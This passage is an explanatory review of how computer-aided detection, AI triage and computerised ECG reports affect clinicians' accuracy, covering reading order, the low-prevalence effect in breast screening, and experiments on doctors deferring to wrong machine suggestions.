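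When CAD marked nothing on an image containing a cancer, searching first made no significant difference to how often readers missed the cancer. The order also made little difference in the veterinary experiment when the AI had flagged nothing. A modest benefit could have gone undetected in these comparisons. Still, there is better evidence that reading first protects people from misleading marks than that it protects them from a misleading absence of marks, which is the more worrying failure in screening.

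### Whether the first search is a full search

If people search less carefully because they expect help, second-reader use loses part of its purpose. The most direct evidence that this happens is an eye-tracking experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which non-experts covered less of an image when CAD was to follow. Kunar argues that the students' results suggest otherwise, since they missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first. However, every condition in that experiment involved CAD, so it can't show whether the students searched as carefully at first as they would have if they had expected no help. Their first answers took only about 1.3 seconds on average, and their second answers about half a second.

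The veterinary radiologists' reading times leave the same doubt. Those who answered before seeing the AI's results and those who saw them from the start both averaged about 190 seconds per case, including time spent on the results. Answering first may have added no time because the first group searched less thoroughly, or because the second group spent longer considering the AI's advice. Individual speeds also varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference between the groups.

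Radiologists may be more disciplined than students, especially when they have to record a decision before the computer's output appears. An instruction to look first, as in Denmark's Capital Region, is easier to ignore if the reader can display the marks with one click.

### Speed, false recalls and practice

Concurrent use could save considerable time in a screening programme. A radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms a year at 35 seconds each spends about 97 hours on them. Second-reader use would add about 57 hours if it lengthened the work by the same proportion as in the 2013 lung study. The increase is probably smaller for mammograms, because a mammogram has only a few images to check again and a CT scan has many. Neither the students nor the veterinary radiologists made significantly more false alarms with one order than with the other, so false recalls are little reason to prefer either.

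A separate first reading may be worth the extra time for a radiologist who is good at finding cancers alone, because it preserves decisions that wrong advice might have changed. A less accurate reader has more to gain from following the software. In the Italian experiment, sensitivity rose from 56.7% to 79.7% with concurrent AI among the half of the radiologists with lower unaided sensitivity, and from 81.8% to 89.2% among the other half. But less accurate readers may also have the greatest need to practise searching alone.

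Second-reader use gives readers practice at reading unaided on every case, so it could plausibly preserve their skill over the years, but nobody has shown that it does. The experiments measured accuracy, reading time or agreement with the software over a few sessions, and did not follow readers through years of using either order. The 107 American radiologists who read both with and without CAD had kept their unaided accuracy, but there was no similar group of concurrent users for comparison.

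*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) covers five years in which radiologists used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Their disagreements with the AI fell sharply in the first two years and then levelled off. The radiologists may have come to rely on the AI too much or may have learned from it, and only testing them with the AI switched off could distinguish these explanations.

A proper test would randomly assign radiologists to read cases either before or after seeing the AI output, keep them in that order for several years, and have them all read comparable cases without AI at the beginning and the end. It would also have to check how thoroughly the group that read first searched each case before the output appeared.

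## How the share of cancers among the images affects detection

In the main mammogram experiments described so far, between a fifth and two-thirds of the images showed cancer, far more than in screening. This matters because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. AI triage makes the effect more important because sorting mammograms by score creates one group with many cancers and another with almost none.

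### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent objects, like those in an airport X-ray of a suitcase. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also made fewer false alarms when tools were rare.

A stricter decision threshold is part of the explanation. When almost nothing is a target, a doubtful shape is probably harmless. Someone who wanted only to make as few errors as possible would set the criterion C at

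C = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

where p is the share of images with a target. For the radiologist in the earlier example, whose d′ is 2.44, C would be 0 if half of the women had cancer and 1.88 if 1% did. At 1.88, that radiologist would catch only a quarter of the cancers. Radiologists use a much lower threshold than this, because missing a cancer is far worse than a false alarm, but rarity can still make them more reluctant to recall.

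People also give up the search sooner when targets are rare. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found that prevalence affected people's decision threshold and how long they took to decide that a picture had no target, but not their d′. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) cites eye-tracking evidence that most misses of rare targets happened when people stopped searching before looking directly at the target. Haste doesn't fully explain the effect, which persisted when researchers told people to slow down or made them wait before answering. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people miss rare targets because their attention drifts more often when there is rarely anything to find.

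### Known cancers in a working clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether the rarity of cancer affects how well radiologists detect it at work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 from women who had stayed healthy for at least two years to the normal screening work of a Boston hospital, under invented names. Each planted case was read by one of 14 breast radiologists, who had 5 to 30 years of experience and had agreed to take part. None reported recognising a case as planted. The added cases raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

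Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. The d′ and C values in the table are calculated from the published error rates.

| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% | 1.79 | −0.28 |

The difference in missed cancers is probably not due to chance, but the difference in false alarms could be. The 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were visible, since each was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six.

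Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. A comparison that varied only prevalence would be hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice if half of their real patients had cancer, and few could spare the time to read thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory. They doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. But a false alarm in a laboratory harms nobody, which could make readers more willing to report a doubtful finding. Readers who know they are taking part in an experiment may also search more carefully.

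The error rates suggest that the radiologists lowered their threshold in the laboratory and were also better there at telling cases with cancer from cases without it. If they had only lowered their threshold enough to raise false alarms from 20% to 27%, they would have missed about 23% of the cancers, but they missed 12%. The improvement could reflect a longer search or better working conditions. It could also be chance, because the clinic figures rest on a single reading of each case.

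*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review, suggests based on this experiment that low prevalence might cause about half of the errors in screening. This estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the whole gap between clinic and laboratory results to prevalence. Still, a radiologist who finds 88% of the cancers in a test set may well find a smaller share at work without having lost any skill.

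### How overall accuracy can stay the same

In a 2003 laboratory study, David Gur and colleagues varied how often abnormalities such as lung nodules and rib fractures appeared, and the readers' AUC hardly changed. Prevalence could still have affected how readily they reported abnormalities, because a reader who becomes more reluctant to report anything moves to a different point on the same ROC curve, which leaves the AUC unchanged. According to Evans and colleagues, Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a shift in their threshold for reporting an abnormality.

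If readers had searched much less thoroughly when disease was rare, their AUC should have fallen. Gur's result therefore suggests that ending searches early had little effect in that laboratory, though radiologists may search more carefully in an experiment than in routine work.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (an average effect size of 1.80). The change in d′, which measures how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, was small and could have been due to chance (0.13). Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. Reluctance increased more in experiments where people learned after each picture whether they had been right. Radiologists seldom learn this immediately, so such experiments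 may exaggerate the effect in screening. Smaller studies also tended to report larger increases in reluctance, which suggests that the average of 1.80 is too high.

Evidence from Swedish mammograms also suggests that the share of cancers affects radiologists' threshold for recalling women. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists double-read 758 old screening mammograms without telling them how common cancer was. Half the mammograms came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Sensitivity was 81%, compared with 61% when other radiologists had read the same mammograms in ordinary screening. Specificity was only 67%, compared with 98%, because the new readers recalled 124 of the 379 healthy women, while the original readers had recalled six.

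These figures give a d′ of about 2.4 for the original screening and 1.3 for the new readings. The new readers had no earlier mammograms or patient histories, which may explain why they discriminated less well. But in the Boston experiment, discrimination was better in the session with many cancers. In both experiments, readers used a lower threshold when cancer was common.

### Computer prompts when cancers are rare

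Kunar and colleagues tested how prevalence interacts with CAD in people without medical training. In one experiment, 24 people looked for a particular kind of tumour that the researchers had pasted into real mammograms. In another, 24 different people did the same task with a red box as a CAD prompt. When tumours were rare, the second group saw 5,000 images, 100 of which contained a tumour. The box surrounded the tumour in 60 of these 100 images, marked the wrong place in 20 and was missing from 20.

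| Prompt | Tumours missed at 50% prevalence | Tumours missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the tumour | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on the image | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| No CAD in the experiment | 0.7% | 10.2% |

When tumours were rare, people using CAD missed far more of the tumours it had not boxed than the group without CAD did. Across all 100 tumours, people with CAD missed about 11.5%, slightly more than the 10.2% missed without it. The benefit of correct boxes therefore roughly cancelled out the harm from absent or misplaced ones, although a comparison between different groups is only approximate.

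Kunar and colleagues then made the task more like screening by using several kinds of cancerous and harmless masses. Without CAD, people missed 8.5% of the cancers when masses were common and 20% when they were rare. With CAD, the prevalence effect disappeared, but not because people became better at finding rare cancers that CAD had failed to mark. When CAD put its box in the wrong place, they missed about a quarter of the cancers, whether masses were common or rare. When there was no box, they missed 13.5% when masses were common and 16.3% when they were rare. People seem to have relied on the prompts at either prevalence once the task became hard.

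The participants usually took only a second or two per image, so radiologists may be less affected. Even so, in both the first experiment with CAD and the letter searches by Drew and colleagues, a missing mark did more harm when targets were rare.

### What triage does to the mix of cases

Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 700 of them have cancer, or 7 per 1,000. The software gives its top score to 10% of the women, about the share that *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports for a score of 10. If this group contains 600 of the cancers, it has 60 cancers per 1,000 women. The other 90,000 women have 100 cancers, or 1.1 per 1,000, and often only one radiologist reads their mammograms.

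Published results allow more realistic estimates. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* reports a sensitivity of 72.4% and a specificity of 92.9% for AI used as triage. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which triage could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, a review, describes a more cautious cut-off that reduced the workload by 17% and excluded 1% of the examinations with cancer. The table applies these figures to the same 100,000 women, assuming that the share of mammograms left unread equals the reduction in workload.

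| Source of the shares | Women in the higher-scored group | Cancers in that group | Cancers per 1,000 in that group | Cancers per 1,000 in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 10,000 | 600 | 60 | 1.1 |
| *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* | 7,600 | 507 | 67 | 2.1 |
| Norwegian study | 30,000 | 681 | 23 | 0.3 |
| Cautious cut-off | 83,000 | 693 | 8 | 0.4 |

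The Norwegian figure counts only cancers that screening found, so the lower-scored group would contain more cancers than it shows. Gommers reports that Dutch screening finds about 6,300 cancers a year and that there are another 2,200 interval cancers. Some of these interval cancers would have low scores, though many would also be invisible to a radiologist.

Triage can also raise the share of cancers across all of a radiologist's readings. With ordinary double reading, 7 in every 1,000 readings involve a woman with cancer. If two radiologists read the top group in the assumed example and one reads the rest, 1,300 of the 110,000 readings involve a woman with cancer, or about 12 per 1,000.

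A rough calculation shows how the two groups might affect a radiologist with 85% sensitivity and 92% specificity. It assumes that the threshold moves in proportion to the log odds of cancer, at the rate implied by the Boston experiment. In the lower-scored group, sensitivity would fall to about 80%, so the radiologist would miss four or five more of the 100 cancers but make about 2,100 fewer false recalls. In the top group, sensitivity would rise to about 89%, so the radiologist would find 26 more cancers but make about 340 more false recalls.

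On these assumptions, the prevalence effect would make triage work better overall. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues similarly argue that readers should be more willing to recall high-risk women and less willing to recall low-risk ones. But triage would work worse for women whose cancers the software has wrongly scored low. Those cancers are probably harder for people to see as well, so a starting sensitivity of 85% may be too high. These women may also lose the protection of a second reader. The coverage of CADET II reported a 4 to 14% gain from double reading, so a second reader would add about 3 to 12 cancers to the 85 that one reader would find. Dropping that reader could therefore matter at least as much as the stricter threshold.

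Extreme rarity might reduce detection more than this calculation suggests. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in an airport security game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The lower-scored group in the assumed example has cancer in 0.11% of its images. However, the game mixed rare items with more common ones, and players may have concentrated on the common ones. The closest match in screening is an unusual kind of cancer, such as one visible only as distorted tissue, which readers already face without triage.

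### Leaving the low-scored images unread

If nobody reads the low-scored images, the programme misses every cancer in them that a radiologist could have found. That would be up to 100 cancers in the assumed example, which is clearly too many, but about 19 among 70,000 women with the Norwegian shares. A single radiologist with a sensitivity of 80% would find about 15 of those 19, or one for every 4,600 images. The radiologist would also recall about 1,050 healthy women, even with a false recall rate as low as the Dutch one (about 1.5% of women). The remaining 30,000 mammograms would have three times the usual share of cancers, which should make readers less reluctant to recall.

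A compromise is to have one radiologist read the low-scored images. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes a study by Balta and colleagues in which single reading of mammograms scoring 1 to 7 would have missed no screen-detected cancers and cut the workload by 32.6%. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a simulation that relied more on the software, which cleared women with low scores and recalled those with the highest, leaving radiologists only the cases in between. Workload fell by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%.

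Such simulations usually reuse decisions that radiologists made on unsorted mammograms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues point out that they cannot show how the same radiologists would decide if they knew an image came from a low-risk or high-risk group.

### What a visible score leads the reader to expect

A radiologist who reads only top-scored mammograms would probably soon notice that many of them show cancer, even if the software hides its scores. Mixing high-scored and low-scored cases in one list would avoid this for the first reader. But a second reader who sees only the top group would still know that those cases scored high.

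A visible score immediately changes a radiologist's expectations for each individual woman. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) cites evidence that what people learn from experience affects their search differently from what they are told. An experiment that only changes the number of cancers may therefore not predict how radiologists react to a score.

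Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had their radiologists read the 758 mammograms again with AI scores and marks. The software used a cut-off that suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but half of the women in this set had cancer. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. Across the two reader positions, radiologists changed 168 decisions from positive to negative and only six the other way. The woman had cancer in 57 of the 168. The scores made radiologists more cautious about recalling women, but d′ also rose, from about 1.3 to 1.75.

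It is uncertain whether a score has the same effect under live triage. This laboratory study used one mixed list rather than separate groups of high-scored and low-scored women. In MASAI, the number of readers, the mix of cases and the information on the screen all changed with the score, so the trial's totals can't isolate the effect of expectation. A direct test could hide the score on a random half of the low-scored mammograms and include some known cancers in both halves, using the method of Evans and colleagues.

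### Planted cases and the order of reading

Adding images with known cancers to readers' workload could make cancer seem less rare. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners immediately when they find one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 real searches. About half of the 102 students also did 50 extra searches scattered through one session, each containing a T that the computer pointed out after they answered. These students then found more of the real Ts, with no significant rise in false alarms. A single block of practice with many targets worked about as well for the other students.

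Further experiments suggested that planting extra targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common, rather than through feedback. The benefit was greater for targets that resembled the planted ones. A screening programme would therefore need to plant a realistic variety of cancers, including the kinds its software tends to miss.

Mammograms are also more ambiguous than letters. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) simulated breast screening and found that planted targets helped people find more of the real ones, but false alarms almost tripled in one experiment, to about 20%. The researchers judged this increase too large for real screening. Deliberately misleading feedback can also make people report more targets. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancers.

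The number of planted cases needed could also be a problem. Bringing the lower-scored group in the assumed example back to 7 cancers per 1,000 would take about 530 planted cancers, or one for every 170 real mammograms. Reaching 25%, the overall share of targets in the experiment with scattered Ts, would take about 30,000 and increase the number of mammograms to read by a third. Planting fewer might still be worthwhile as a check on performance, another use that Evans and colleagues propose.

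Changing the order of cases might reduce the number that need to be added. In Wolfe's laboratory, a short period of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports some supporting evidence from airports. The method had not been tried in radiology when that review appeared. Software could start each session with high-scored mammograms, but radiologists would not know immediately which of those women had cancer. Old cases with known outcomes would be closer to the laboratory method because radiologists could get feedback on each one.

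## Experiments with doctors reading ECGs alongside a computer report

Mammography software mostly marks places on the image for the radiologist to interpret, while an ECG machine prints a diagnosis, often at the top of the tracing, where the doctor is likely to see it first. According to Smulyan's *The Computerized ECG* (2018), computers read more than 100 million ECGs a year in the United States. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested how these reports change doctors' readings.

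### How the machine produces its report

The machine turns the voltage in each lead into a series of numbers, hundreds per second, and filters out interference. It finds each heartbeat by its QRS complex, combines similar beats into a cleaner average beat, and marks where the P wave, the QRS complex and the T wave begin and end. From these marks it calculates the heart rate, the intervals, the heights of the waves and the overall direction of the electrical impulse. It then applies a list of rules to the measurements. For example, if the interval from the P wave to the QRS complex exceeds 200 milliseconds, the upper limit of normal, it prints "first-degree AV block", which means the signal passes slowly from the upper chambers to the lower ones.

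A mistake at any step can produce a wrong statement. Smulyan points out that twitching muscles or swapped electrodes can spoil the recording before the program starts. In an early evaluation, Bailey and colleagues compared two programs with hospital cardiologists on 1,150 ECGs. The Mayo Clinic's program agreed with the cardiologists on 47% of them. On another 31%, the two disagreed about diagnostic criteria, and on 22% the program made an error, mostly by failing to recognise a pattern. The other program's errors came mainly from wrong measurements and faulty rules. Disagreements about criteria are common because cardiologists do not all use the same ones. *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians* (Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues, 1989) counts more than 30 sets of criteria for a thickened left ventricle alone.

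Some early programs calculated probabilities instead of applying fixed rules. The one developed in the US Veterans Administration used Bayes' theorem, which combines how common a disease is with how often it produces the measurements in question:

P(disease | measurements) = P(measurements | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(measurements)

Deep-learning programs can learn directly from the waveform, but by 2026 they had added to rule-based programs more than they had replaced them. The smartphone application PMcardio uses deep learning to make diagnoses, and other programs look for problems people cannot see on a tracing, such as a heart that pumps weakly. The reports that ordinary ECG machines print still come largely from measurements and rules. GE HealthCare's *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?* describes this kind of software as "rules-based support". The 23 clinicians in England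 interviewed for *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation* (2024) distrusted the current reports but felt positive about newer AI. In the experiments below, readers saw older kinds of report or suggestions that the researchers had chosen, not the output of a working deep-learning program.

### The first trials with experienced readers

Milliken, Pipberger and colleagues (1983), in *The impact of an ECG computer analysis program on the cardiologist's interpretation*, tested the Veterans Administration program with nine experienced readers. The ECGs came from 180 patients whom doctors had diagnosed by other means. The readers were right 54% of the time before they saw the computer's report and 62% afterwards. The computer alone was right 76% of the time, so the readers must have rejected many of its correct statements and would have done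 better by copying it.

Grauer's team gave 115 hospital ECGs to two primary care physicians and two experts, and later returned them with the computer's report attached. The primary care physicians changed 45% of their readings and the experts changed 39%. Looking at individual changes, 90% of those made by the primary care physicians and 79% of those made by the experts moved towards the computer's report. Half of the primary care physicians' changes brought them closer to the experts, and 17% took them further away.

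Both experts identified a recent heart attack on eight tracings, and the computer gave no strong warning of one on three of these. The primary care physicians missed none of the eight, though they were sometimes less definite about them. The experts agreed completely on only 25 of the 115 tracings, so a reader's measured accuracy can depend on which expert's reading is used as the standard.

In both studies, doctors read each tracing unaided before they saw the computer report. As with CAD, a second look alone might have improved some readings.

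### Randomised comparisons in the 1990s

*The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (Hillson, Connelly and Liu, 1995) avoided that problem by using separate groups. Forty family physicians and general internists around Minneapolis and St. Paul read ten ECGs, each with a short description of a patient based on a real visit. Half of them, chosen at random, also received the computer's reports.

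The physicians with reports spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG. Their readings also matched the patient's actual diagnosis more often, particularly in two cases where the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it. A report may be most useful when it reminds a doctor of a diagnosis they rarely see. But when a report was wrong, the physicians who had it were also more likely to make the same wrong diagnosis.

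Cardiologists also read faster with the report. In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997), 22 cardiologists each read 80 ECGs. The ECGs formed 40 pairs with similar clinical findings, and only one ECG in each pair came with a report. Matching meant a cardiologist did not have to read the same tracing twice, although matched tracings may still differ in difficulty.

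Computer reports cut reading time by 28% on average and brought the cardiologists' readings closer to an expert benchmark, with no increase in false positives. The benefit was greatest for ECGs with many clear-cut diagnoses, where the computer is probably most reliable and copying its statements saves the most writing. These results average over correct and wrong reports, so a gain from the correct ones could hide a loss from the wrong ones, as it did in Taylor's CAD trial.

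### Residents and wrong reports

Theodore Tsai, Douglas Fridsma and Guido Gatti separated the two effects in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (2003). In a randomised crossover trial, thirty internal medicine residents read 23 ECGs, each reading both with and without computer reports. The table shows the share of findings they identified correctly.

| Computer's report | Residents without the report | Residents with the report |
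|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Incorrect | 56.7% | 48.3% |

Correct computer reports raised the residents' accuracy by 15 points. Incorrect reports lowered it by about 8 points, but that drop could be due to chance. Their effect on what the residents wrote was clearer. Residents made the same mistake as the computer 67.7% of the time when they saw its report and 34.6% of the time when they didn't.

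Wrong computer reports can also affect treatment without changing how doctors read the ECG. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave 105 residents a brief case and a single ECG. Some residents also received a false computer report of acute ischaemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle), and the others received no report. The two groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30% of those with the false report recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others.

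Even among residents who thought the ECG showed ischaemia, 54% of those with the report recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those without it. The report may have served as a second opinion that made them confident enough to act. The study used one ECG and assigned residents by having them draw from a stack of handouts, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other cases. Still, the result suggests that experiments that score only the readings understate the influence of a wrong report.

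### One suggested diagnosis or four

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (Novotny, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions, conducted at the University Hospital in Brno, Czech Republic. The participants were 15 junior fellows in cardiology and 15 in other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology. On average they were in their third year after medical school. Each fellow read the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart, for a total of 9,000 readings.

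In one phase, the fellows read ECGs without any suggestions. In another, they saw one suggested diagnosis for each ECG, and half of these suggestions were wrong. Half of the fellows did these two phases in one order and half in the other. In the final phase, everyone chose from four diagnoses, which always included the correct one.

The cardiology fellows agreed with 89.6% of the correct single suggestions and 30.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 87.5% and 42.3% for the other fellows. With correct suggestions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

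Novotny's team estimated how each kind of suggestion affected the odds of a correct reading, apparently using incorrect suggestions as the baseline. The table gives the odds ratios recalculated relative to no suggestion, and shows what they would mean for a fellow who is right half the time unaided.

| What the fellow saw | Odds of a correct reading, relative to no suggestion | Correct readings if 50% are correct unaided |
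|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 1 | 50% |
| One wrong diagnosis | 0.7 | 42% |
| One correct diagnosis | 7.8 | 89% |
| Four diagnoses, one of them correct | 3.2 | 76% |

*Automation bias in medicine* (Bond et al., 2018) appears to report the same 9,000 readings as the 2017 paper, so the two count as one experiment. The 2018 paper reports larger drops in accuracy when the computer's suggestion was wrong, 43% among cardiology fellows and 59% among the other readers. These figures probably compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after correct ones. In the 2017 analysis, a wrong suggestion could not have lowered accuracy by more than about eight percentage points from the unaided level, whatever that level was.

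The second paper also tests whether the fellows' confidence could reveal their mistakes. Wrong suggestions lowered confidence but made it less predictive of accuracy. A hospital could not rely on doctors' doubts to find the readings that need checking, because even a computer model that used confidence, age, experience and specialty correctly predicted whether a reading was right only 65% of the time. That was about 6.6 percentage points better than always guessing the most common result.

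Four suggestions did better than one partly because of the experiment's design. The list of four always contained the answer, while the single suggestion was wrong half the time. A fellow who knew half the diagnoses and guessed the rest at random from the list would score 62.5%. If the fellow could rule out two of the four options before each guess, the score would rise to 75%, close to the 76% in the table. The four-diagnosis phase also came last, after the fellows had read every ECG twice, although nobody had told them how they had done.

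Novotny's team also suggest that a single diagnosis can anchor people, so that they adjust too little from it, whereas a list makes them compare the possibilities. This is plausible, but the list always included the correct diagnosis, and the experiment cannot separate that help from the effect of comparing options. Participants still did better with a single correct diagnosis than with the list. Based on the figures in the table, a single suggestion would help as much as a list of four if it were right about 73% of the time. A real machine's list would also sometimes omit the correct diagnosis, so the advantage of showing several diagnoses could disappear with good software.

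Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation*, describe a different way to offer possible diagnoses. The reader first annotates the tracing, and the program then suggests diagnoses that fit those annotations. The reader therefore has to examine the tracing before seeing any suggestion, but the suggestions will not account for any feature the reader overlooks.

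### Advice before or after the doctor's own answer

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, had 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena, Italy, diagnose 20 ECGs with a pretend AI that was right 70% of the time. They randomly assigned 21 readers to give an initial answer before seeing the AI's diagnosis and 23 to see it from the start. The unaided figures below come from those initial answers.

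| Readers | Unaided | AI shown after a first answer | AI shown from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| Experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

Readers who answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis remained less accurate than the AI, mainly because they kept their wrong answers, as the veterinary radiologists had. Readers who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start were more accurate than the AI. Even if they accepted every correct diagnosis, they must have been right on about 40% of the ECGs the AI got wrong, so they were not simply copying it. Nobody measured this second group's unaided accuracy, and differences between the groups may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough that the order probably mattered.

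This result favours showing advice immediately, but Kunar's students missed fewer cancers when they searched before seeing it. A difference between the tasks could explain the conflicting results. A student can miss a tumour by not searching the right part of the image. An ECG reader usually sees the whole tracing and has to work out what it means, so a suggested diagnosis provides something to check against the waves.

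The readers also received a written explanation for each diagnosis, prepared by a cardiologist who had made 40% of them wrong or partly irrelevant. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made readers who answered first more likely to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) reports that novices' trust in AI rose significantly during the experiment, while experts' trust did not.

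### The study of 892 readers

Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals*, tested a much wider range of people, including medical students, nurses, residents, primary care physicians and cardiology fellows, but not fully trained cardiologists. The 892 participants read 30 ECGs with a short clinical description, then read the same 30 in a new order, this time with the computer's report.

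Accuracy rose by 15.1 percentage points. Medical students gained the most (19.9 points) and cardiology fellows the least (10.9), perhaps because the fellows had less room to improve. Participants also took 52 seconds less per ECG.

By the second phase, participants had already worked through each tracing and read about each patient, so they might have been faster and more accurate even without the computer report. They all completed the phases in the same order, and no group repeated the ECGs without help, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from practice.

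Earlier experiments suggest that practice explains part of the difference. Hillson's separate groups differed by 15 seconds per ECG rather than 52, and the reports raised overall accuracy by about 6.5 points in Tsai's crossover trial. Those trials had different readers and older software, so the comparison is rough.

The average gain also combines correct and incorrect reports, so it does not show whether nurses, for instance, could recognise a bad one.

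### Deference and the cost of errors

Correct reports helped in every experiment that examined them separately, and wrong reports misled at least some readers. The trade-off looks better than for CAD on mammograms. In Tsai's trial, correct reports raised accuracy by 15.0 points and wrong ones lowered it by 8.4. By the formula used for the mammogram experiments, the reports would therefore help on average unless more than about 64% of them were wrong. The same break-even rate was 35% and 5% in the CAD experiments. Residents gained more because they often did not know the diagnosis, and the report supplied it.

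Machines do better than that break-even rate, though not always by much. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) found errors in about 39% of the automatic readings for 526 patients. At that rate, the residents in Tsai's trial would still gain about six points. But this average counts a missed heart attack the same as a minor difference in wording, and a few dangerous errors could outweigh many small improvements.

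Non-specialists seem to defer to the computer more than specialists do, though the evidence, while consistent, is not strong in any one experiment. In Brno, non-specialists agreed with wrong suggestions more often, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Grauer's comparison involved only two physicians of each kind. Non-specialists also make more of the computer's mistakes without seeing its report, so their higher agreement is not all deference. Even so, they often have to act on an unchecked report. *Performance of seven ECG interpretation programs* notes that less experienced physicians increasingly read ECGs and rely more on the computer, and that a cardiologist's confirmed reading often arrives late.

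Distrusting the computer's report may not do much to protect doctors from its errors. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, the published version of the study, reports that several clinicians in the English interviews had learned to ignore the computer's report. Yet one described feeling uneasy when the computer reported a heart attack that the clinician could not find on the tracing. A doctor in that position may order another test or treat more aggressively, even while believing the report is wrong.

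### Unaided readings without an unexposed group

None of these experiments had measured the same readers earlier or included a comparison group that had worked without reports, so the unaided readings cannot show whether years of using reports had changed anyone's skill. *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, a talk on the Brno research, raises the possibility that automated diagnoses reduce people's skills, but the research's three phases took place over a few months, which is too short a period to test this.

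*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) uses the Siena data to compare ways of combining doctors with AI, and the comparison includes the risk of deskilling. The ratings of that risk are general judgements, not measurements of anyone's skill over time.

Nearly all the participants in the recent experiments trained when computer reports were common. The Brno fellows, for example, averaged about 29 years old. But adoption was gradual, and Grauer's team estimate that computers processed only about 15% of American ECGs in 1983. Some older doctors in the 1990s trials had therefore probably learned to read ECGs without computer reports. Comparing them with younger colleagues would not isolate the effect of the reports, because the older doctors also had more experience.

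Comparing experiments from different decades does not show whether skill has improved either, because the experiments judged readings against different standards. Without computer help, the experienced readers in the 1983 trial were right 54% of the time, and the experts in Siena 66%. In the 1983 trial, Milliken's team checked the readings against evidence from outside the ECG, which sometimes reveals disease that no reader could have seen on the tracing. The Siena researchers used the reference diagnoses of an online ECG collection.

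## ECG reading ability and errors after decades of computer reports

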